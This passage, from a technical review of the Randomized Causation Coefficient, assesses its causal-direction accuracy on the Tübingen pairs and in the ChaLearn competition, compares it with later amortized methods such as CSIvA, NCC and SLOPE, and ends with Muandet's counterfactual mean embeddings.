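| Synthetic pairs before mirroring | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Gaussians in the cause | 5 | 3 |
| Points that define the curve | 10 | 5 |
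| Simulator settings | fixed | tuned to the unlabelled test pairs |
| Accuracy | 79% | 81.61% |

The improvement is about two pairs. The earlier simulator did nearly as well without the formal tuning, so access to the test inputs can't explain much of the final score.

The exact figure doesn't match a whole number of correct answers out of 82 pairs, since 66 would give 80.49% and 67 would give 81.71%. A misprint seems unlikely, because the 77.2% reported for a support vector machine on the same task doesn't match a whole number either. The scores are probably weighted, or averaged over several runs of a method that involves random draws, but the authors don't specify which.

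This affects how much the result can tell us. If the 82 pairs were independent, the standard error would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.816\times 0.184}{82}} \approx 0.043,$$

or about 4 percentage points, and a 95% interval would run from roughly 73% to 90%. If pairs from the same dataset always stood or fell together, the test would contain at most about 31 independent cases. The standard error would then be about 7 points and the interval would run from 68% to 95%. Even so, RCC would be clearly better than guessing, provided that the labels are right.

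It is less certain that RCC is better than its rivals. The authors compare it with ANM and IGCI, but show those two methods' results only as curves on a plot. For the original ANM method, Mooij and colleagues reported 63%, give or take 10 points, on 95 weighted pairs. That is well below RCC's 81.61%, but it comes from a different release and perhaps a different way of scoring. Such differences can affect results. IGCI scored around 80% in a 2012 evaluation, much like RCC, but its advantage over guessing shrank when Mooij and colleagues used more pairs and more conservative weights. They concluded that collecting more pairs was a higher priority than developing more methods.

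The plot in the RCC papers shows accuracy against *decision rate*. Each method ranks the pairs by confidence and classifies only the top 10%, then the top 20%, and so on up to all of them. If confidence tracks correctness, accuracy should start high on the left and fall towards the overall figure on the right. A grey area marks accuracies that guessing could plausibly produce. The left side is easy to misread because 10% of 82 pairs is only about eight, and getting seven of eight right would not be significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test. Mooij and colleagues had published such curves but stopped because readers could easily overinterpret them.

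It is also unclear which features of the data the forest had learned to use. In Mooij and colleagues' tests on the real pairs, one of the better versions of IGCI simply picks as the cause the variable with the larger ratio of standard deviation to range. It ignores the relationship between x and y, and it did not do well on simulated data. RCC receives separate embeddings of x and y, so it could use similar differences. The authors don't report a run without those embeddings, and they left the interpretation of the learned features to future work.

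### How far the theorems cover the test

The experiment used 10,000 datasets (not counting mirrored copies), each with 1,000 points, and 1,000 cosines. At these sizes, the bound in Theorem 6 came to 1.48, which guarantees nothing. The theorem does not apply to the random forest anyway, because a tree's output jumps when an input crosses a threshold, which violates the Lipschitz condition. Lopez-Paz and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and say they used forests because they gave the best results. Support vector machines satisfy the condition and scored 77.2%, only about four pairs lower. If the authors chose the forest because of its Tübingen score, 81.61% slightly overstates its accuracy, but the approach evidently works without violating the theorem's conditions.

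A more serious gap is that the training and test pairs came from different sources. In the preprint, the authors wrote that they were "certain" the test data would not exactly follow the training distribution, and gave this as a reason for using a forest, whose averaging makes predictions more stable. The later tuning brought the synthetic scatter plots closer to the real ones, but it could not do the same for the labels because it did not use the real labels. If the scatter plots were exactly the same but additive noise models fit only from effect to cause, the tuning would produce the same settings and the classifier would get nearly every direction wrong.

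The theorems assume that the shape of a distribution is linked to its causal direction in the same way in real data as in the simulator. The score on the Tübingen pairs suggests that this is true for most of those pairs. Because the procedure includes tuning on the test inputs, a user with a new collection of datasets would have to tune and train again to repeat it faithfully.

### The 2014 competition

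In ChaLearn's second round, the same organisers supplied the training and test pairs, so the assumption of a single mother distribution was much more reasonable. The preprint lists 20,000 training pairs, 4,050 validation pairs and 4,050 test pairs, with 18% of the data real, but the conference paper gives 16,199 training pairs. Entrants needed a score that was high for X → Y, low for Y → X and near zero for pairs that were independent or shared a hidden common cause.

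The authors replaced the forest with two gradient-boosting classifiers, which build decision trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of those before it. The first estimated the probability $p_1$ that either variable causes the other, and the second the probability $p_2$ that the direction is X → Y. The final score was

$$p_1\,(2p_2 - 1).$$

A pair with $p_1$ = 0.9 and $p_2$ = 0.8 scores 0.54. If the second classifier favors neither class ($p_2$ = 0.5), the score is 0 no matter how likely a causal link is.

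The organisers ranked entries by *bidirectional AUC*. AUC, the area under the curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The bidirectional version averages two AUCs, one for picking out X → Y from everything else and one for picking out Y → X. RCC scored 0.73 in about two minutes of computing time, according to the journal paper, or 0.74 in a minute and a half, according to the conference paper. It came third and won the prize for the fastest code. The first-place entry scored about 0.83 and took thirty minutes.

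With over 4,000 test pairs, a gap of that size is unlikely to be due to chance. The biases that Lopez-Paz and colleagues suspected in the challenge data may explain part of it. RCC could not have used the variance of Y, for example, because the authors had rescaled every variable to variance 1. But they did not estimate how much of the gap came from such biases, and the journal version doesn't mention the biases. Other hand-made features had a reasonable causal motivation. Kalainathan and colleagues describe Jarfo, one of the strongest programs across both rounds, which gave its classifier the IGCI score, regression residuals and a measure of how the conditional distributions vary. That last feature alone scores 0.69 on the Tübingen pairs. The winner quite possibly did better partly because its features contained earlier researchers' ideas about causation, which RCC had to learn from examples.

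RCC had a clear advantage over the older methods in this setting. IGCI was barely better than guessing on the 20,000 training pairs, and ANM was too slow to run on them.

### Time, hidden causes and larger graphs

The conference paper also tests whether RCC can tell if a recording is running forwards or backwards. The data were electroencephalography (EEG) signals, which measure electrical activity in the brain, split into series in which earlier values influence later ones. The labels for this task are indisputable. RCC was right 82.66% of the time, matching the best result of a 2009 method by Peters and colleagues, which fits a time-series model in each direction and prefers the one whose residuals are independent of past values. The user of that method must set two parameters without guidance. RCC avoids that choice but needed 10,000 separate series for training. The signals came from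 a single subject in a brain-computer interface competition, so the result is weak evidence of how RCC would perform on other kinds of time series.

Lopez-Paz and colleagues again used the ChaLearn data to train two classifiers. One distinguished direct causation from a hidden common cause with 80% accuracy, and the other distinguished independent from dependent variables with 88% accuracy. These results are hard to judge because the authors don't report how common each class was. If all four kinds of pair were equally common, always answering "direct causation" would score 67% on the first task, and always answering "dependent" would score 75% on the second. The first classifier also only had to recognise the kinds of hidden common cause that the organisers had put into their data.

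Finally, the authors extended RCC to more than two variables. They trained a classifier on synthetic triples to decide whether the arrow between two variables ran one way, ran the other way or was absent, given a third variable as context. For each pair, they averaged the probabilities over every possible third variable and kept the most likely option. They then deleted the least confident arrows until no loops remained.

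In the resulting graph for a dataset of cars, weight causes horsepower and fuel economy, and release date causes fuel economy, acceleration and horsepower. In the graph for a dataset of abalone, a kind of sea snail, age causes all the other measurements, and the weights of the meat, viscera and shell cause the total weight. Most of these links are sensible, but the abalone graph also has height causing length and diameter, which is harder to believe because all three presumably increase together as the animal grows. The authors had no reference graph to check against and report no error rate, so these two examples show only that the procedure can produce a mostly plausible graph.

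## How later tests and methods have judged the approach

RCC learned from simulated pairs and scored well on real ones, but Muandet and his coauthors had not measured how much the simulated and real pairs could differ before the method failed. Montagna, Cairney-Leeming and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying amortized causal discovery with transformers*, measured this for CSIvA, a later program of the same type. CSIvA is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models. It reads a whole dataset and returns a probability for each possible causal graph. This approach is called *amortized causal discovery* because nearly all the computing happens once, in training, and each new dataset then needs only a quick pass through the network.

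### Training on one mechanism and testing on another

Montagna and colleagues trained each network on 15,000 simulated datasets of 1,500 points each. The mechanisms were linear, nonlinear with additive noise, or *post-nonlinear*, which here meant adding noise to a function of the cause and cubing the result. They standardised the variables so that the network could not infer the causal direction from their scales. They then measured its error rate on 1,500 new datasets, where guessing would give 0.5.

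When the test datasets came from the same kind of model as the training data, most networks had an error close to zero and did about as well as algorithms designed for that kind of model. On a type of mechanism missing from the training data, the error was close to 0.5. Changing only the noise distribution sometimes did little harm and sometimes a lot, and it was hard to predict which.

Another experiment shows where the network's answers come from. Let X and N be independent variables with the Gumbel distribution, a skewed distribution with density exp(−x − e⁻ˣ), and let Y = −X + N. The joint density is

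$$p(x,y)=\exp\left(-2x-y-e^{-x}(1+e^{-y})\right).$$

We can also start from Y. Give Y the density e⁻ʸ/(1 + e⁻ʸ)², and let

$$X=\log(1+e^{-Y})+\tilde N,$$

where Ñ is independent of Y and has density exp(−2n − e⁻ⁿ). Multiplying the two densities gives the same formula for p(x, y), because the factor (1 + e⁻ʸ)² cancels. So a linear model in which X causes Y and a nonlinear additive noise model in which Y causes X produce exactly the same data. Each is identifiable among models of its own type.

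A network trained only on the linear version got the direction right on new data from that version, and a network trained only on the nonlinear version did equally well on nonlinear data. The two networks should therefore give opposite answers for the same dataset. A third network, trained on equal amounts of both, did no better than guessing. Networks trained on various mixtures of linear and nonlinear data with Gaussian noise also failed on linear Gaussian pairs, which was unavoidable.

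### Whether the assumptions went away

Montagna and colleagues conclude that amortized methods still need assumptions about how the data arose, and that users make these assumptions when they choose the training data. They contrast this conclusion with the hope in the 2015 paper that learning would "greatly reduce the need of explicitly crafting identifiability conditions a-priori". They read that hope as a hypothesis that trained methods could go beyond the limits of identifiability.

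That is a stronger claim than the sentence they quote. Lopez-Paz and colleagues had ruled out fully general causal inference in 2014, and Lopez-Paz still described learnability as an assumption in 2016. An equal mixture of the two Gumbel models gives the same joint distribution two different labels, so it is not identifiable by the 2015 paper's definition. Lopez-Paz and colleagues would therefore have predicted the third network's failure.

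The failure on unseen mechanisms is more damaging, because RCC's practical appeal was that a classifier trained on a crude simulator would work on real data that nobody knew how to simulate. If RCC behaves like CSIvA, it can work only on real data whose mechanisms resemble the simulated ones.

Montagna and colleagues also found a partial remedy, which was to divide the same total of 15,000 datasets among two or three types of mechanism. On linear and nonlinear test data, the error fell to about 0.2, from about 0.5 for networks that had not seen the relevant type. It was lower still on post-nonlinear data. Mixing six noise distributions brought the error below 0.1 in nearly every case. Nobody had to devise a new statistical test for the combined class of models, much as the 2015 authors had hoped.

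However, somebody did have to check that the combined class was safe, since the Gumbel example shows that two identifiable classes can conflict. The check is a short argument. Suppose a pair fits a post-nonlinear model in both directions,

$$Y=f_2(f_1(X)+N_Y),\qquad X=g_2(g_1(Y)+N_X),$$

with f₂ and g₂ invertible. Write Ỹ for the sum inside f₂ and X̃ for the sum inside g₂. Then

$$\tilde Y=f_1(g_2(\tilde X))+N_Y,\qquad \tilde X=g_1(f_2(\tilde Y))+N_X,$$

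so X̃ and Ỹ fit an additive noise model in both directions. Hoyer and colleagues had proved that this happens only in exceptional cases. Linear and additive noise models are post-nonlinear models in which f₂ changes nothing, so the argument covers all three types of mechanism. It rules out exact ties in all but those cases, though a finite dataset can still come from a distribution too close to a tie to call.

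Mixed training lets a network handle several types of mechanism, but it also has a drawback, since the training data can't include every possible noise distribution. Some classical algorithms work with any noise distribution, but only if the noise is additive.

The study tested only CSIvA, with two variables, and did not run RCC. Montagna and colleagues argue that their conclusions apply more widely because, with unlimited data, all such methods approximate the same probabilities. This argument is convincing for the Gumbel mixture, which no method could get right, but less so for unseen mechanisms, where the result depends on how the classifier extrapolates. A random forest using averaged cosines may extrapolate differently from a transformer.

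### Reruns of RCC and its first successor

Other researchers have run RCC on the Tübingen pairs as a baseline for their own methods. For *Causal Inference via Kernel Deviance Measures* (2018), Mitrovic, Sejdinovic and Teh ran the original RCC code on 95 pairs from version 1.0 of the collection. RCC scored 64.67%, compared with 59.5% for ANM and 66.2% for a post-nonlinear method.

This is 17 points below the original result of 81.61%. The 13 additional pairs can't explain the whole drop. If RCC had still got 67 of the original 82 right and missed every new pair, it would have scored 71% before weighting. The rest may come from the weights for related pairs, or from the simulator's settings, which Mitrovic and colleagues don't mention retuning for their own set of pairs.

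RCC's first successor was the Neural Causation Coefficient (NCC), which Lopez-Paz described in his thesis. NCC replaces RCC's fixed random cosines with a neural network that learns what to compute for each point while it learns to classify. It classified 79% of the 100 real pairs in version 1.0 correctly. Lopez-Paz chose the network that did best on held-out simulated pairs, without using the real pairs to choose. He left a detailed comparison with RCC for future work.

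Two later studies retrained these programs on far less data. Ton, Sejdinovic and Fukumizu (2020), in *Meta Learning for Causal Direction*, divided 99 Tübingen pairs into five groups, trained RCC on four groups at a time (about 79 pairs) and tested it on the fifth. Wu and Fukumizu (2020), in *Causal Mosaic*, tested NCC on each of 102 pairs after training it on the others.

| Test | Training data | Pairs tested | Accuracy |
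|---|---|---|---|
| RCC, 2015 | 10,000 simulated pairs and their mirror images | 82 | 81.61% |
| NCC, 2016 | simulated pairs | 100 | 79% |
| RCC, 2018 | simulated pairs | 95 | 64.67% |
| RCC, 2020 | about 79 real pairs | 99 | 39% |
| NCC, 2020 | 101 real pairs | 102 | 51.8% |

The two results from 2020 don't contradict the earlier ones, because neither rerun followed the original procedure. Both papers attribute the poor scores at least partly to a lack of training data. Ton and colleagues' tests on simulated pairs support this. They trained RCC on 100 pairs and tested it on 200 more from the same source, so the training and test data shared a mother distribution. RCC was right 92% of the time on one collection, 67% on another and 50% on a third. The causes in the third collection were drawn from mixtures of Gaussians, as they are in RCC's own simulator. A hundred training pairs were evidently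 too few for that collection, even though the training and test data matched.

These reruns also show how much NCC depends on the simulator. It learned almost nothing from about a hundred real pairs, whereas it had reached 79% accuracy when trained on simulated pairs.

Wu and Fukumizu did get good results from real pairs with their own method, which scored 81.5%. It needed few examples because it assumes that small groups of pairs share a mechanism and that one can recover the independent hidden causes behind the two variables. The score may be somewhat too high, though, because they left out only one pair at a time, so closely related pairs, such as one using life expectancy from a different period, could remain in the training set.

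### Scores on the Tübingen pairs in 2025 and 2026

Brogueira and Figueiredo (2026), in *Bivariate Causal Discovery Using Rate-Distortion MDL*, compared 17 existing methods with four versions of their own. SLOPE was the most accurate, at 73.3%. It fits a regression in each direction and chooses the direction whose function and leftover errors take fewer bits in total to describe. The best version of the new method, RDMDL-FD, also counts the bits needed to describe the cause. It scored 71.9%, while ANM scored 60.4%.

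Brogueira and Figueiredo aimed to include every method with usable public code, but RCC is missing from both their main table and the appendix, where they collect published scores for methods they did not run. The omission is odd because the software toolbox they used for ANM also contains RCC.

RCC's original 81.61% would put it at the top of their table, but the comparison is not fair, because SLOPE's own score varies by almost ten points across evaluations. *Distinguishing Cause from Effect Using Quantiles* (2018) gives SLOPE 75% when every Tübingen pair counts equally and 83% with weights, while the 2026 figure is 73.3%. The eight-point gap between RCC in 2015 and SLOPE in 2026 could easily come from the choice of pairs and weights.

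A method's score also depends on the code used to run it. In the 2018 paper, ANM gets every pair right in a simulated collection with additive noise, which is what it assumes. The toolbox version that Brogueira and Figueiredo used got 51% of the pairs in that collection right. Ton and colleagues took RCC from the same toolbox, and Wu and Fukumizu took NCC from it, which is another reason to be cautious about the low scores of RCC and NCC in those studies.

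SLOPE did best on the real Tübingen pairs but got only 18% of the simulated additive-noise pairs right. Another method, bQCD, got all of the simulated pairs right and 69.6% of the real ones. Accuracy on additive-noise simulations is therefore a poor guide to accuracy on the Tübingen pairs, which is a problem for RCC because it was trained only on simulations of that kind.

Some of the real pairs may contain little information about causal direction. *Nonlinear Causal Discovery through a Sequential Edge Orientation Approach* (2025) describes a likelihood test that can leave a pair undecided. Of 98 Tübingen pairs, one version left 63 undecided and was right on 24 of the other 35. A second version left 66 undecided and was right on 23 of the other 32. The undecided pairs had an average correlation of 0.49, which the paper takes as a sign of a strong linear relationship. If many of them are close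 to the linear Gaussian case, a method that always picks a direction must be guessing on some of them or using other clues.

Brogueira and Figueiredo note one such clue, which may be an accident of the collection. Its causes tend to take fewer distinct values than its effects, so a method could score well by calling the variable with fewer values the cause, without detecting causation. To check their own method, they repeated the test using only pairs in which both variables took many values, and the method did about as well as before. RCC could not have learned this shortcut from its training labels, because all its simulated variables were continuous.

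### Building a more realistic simulator

If the assumptions are in the training data, it makes sense to improve the simulator that produces them. Brogueira and Figueiredo (2025), in *Rethinking Bivariate Causal Discovery Through the Lens of Exchangeability*, did this with a generator considerably different from RCC's. It draws the effect's mechanism from eight families of functions, including linear, exponential, logarithmic and power-law. A hidden variable is an input to the function instead of always being added to its output, so the noise need not be additive. The generator also imitates the range of sample sizes in the Tübingen collection.

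Brogueira and Figueiredo then gave more weight to some kinds of simulated pair than to others, to make the whole set resemble the Tübingen pairs. They used the accuracy of nine existing methods as a guide, because a method that does well on the real pairs should do about equally well on realistic simulated ones. SynthNN, a neural network trained only on the simulated set, performed competitively on the real pairs. They take this as strong evidence that the generator is realistic.

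The evidence would be stronger if the simulator had never been fitted to the test set. Unlike RCC's tuning, this weighting used accuracy scores, which require labels, so some information about the right answers entered the training data. The few scores contain only a little of that information, far too little for memorising individual pairs, but a new collection of real pairs would still be a better test of both SynthNN and RCC.

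### From pairs to graphs, and back to explicit rules

RCC built larger graphs from separate decisions about pairs of variables, whereas CSIvA estimates probabilities for whole graphs. CSIvA can also train on data from experiments that force a variable to take certain values. AVICI, which Lars Lorch, Schölkopf and colleagues introduced in 2022, likewise predicts whole graphs and can learn from experiments. Lorch and colleagues tested whether a model trained with Gaussian noise could handle two other noise distributions, but they kept the class of mechanism fixed. According to Montagna and colleagues, researchers had mostly neglected such tests of amortized methods.

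Other researchers kept the kernel embeddings but put more causal structure back into the method. Ton and colleagues trained a single network to generate the effect from the cause, random noise and an embedding of the conditional distribution, which indicates the kind of dataset. Their method generates data in both directions and selects the direction whose generated data are closer to the real data, measured by the distance between their kernel mean embeddings. They trained the network on 100 simulated datasets, compared with the 10,000 that RCC had used before mirroring.

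Mitrovic and colleagues made training optional. They assume that if X causes Y, the complexity of the distribution of Y at a given x does not depend on x. This complexity cannot be computed, so they use the length of the conditional distribution's embedding instead and choose the direction in which this length varies less. A majority vote over several kernel settings scored 78.71% in the test where RCC scored 64.67%. The method uses the same mathematical tools as RCC but relies on the kind of hand-made causal principle that RCC was meant to replace.

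### Muandet's later work

Muandet's later research on causation took up a different problem. In *Counterfactual Mean Embeddings* (2021), Muandet, Motonobu Kanagawa and colleagues take the direction of causation as given and ask how a treatment changes the whole distribution of an outcome. A drug might leave average blood pressure unchanged while making very high and very low readings more common, and a comparison of averages would not show this.

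To see what would have happened to treated patients without the drug, one can't simply look at untreated patients, who may be younger or healthier. The method estimates the distribution of outcomes among untreated people with given characteristics x, and then averages over the characteristics of the treated group. In terms of embeddings,

$$\mu_{\text{counterfactual}}=\int \mu_{Y_0\mid X_0=x}\;dP_{X_1}(x),$$

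where the subscripts 0 and 1 refer to the untreated and treated groups. With a characteristic kernel, the distance between this embedding and that of the treated group's actual outcomes measures the drug's effect on the whole distribution.

This requires *unconfoundedness*, which means that no unrecorded factor influences both who receives the treatment and how they fare. The data alone can't establish this, just as they can't determine the causal direction of a linear Gaussian pair. Muandet and his co-authors state it as an assumption rather than trying to learn it from examples.
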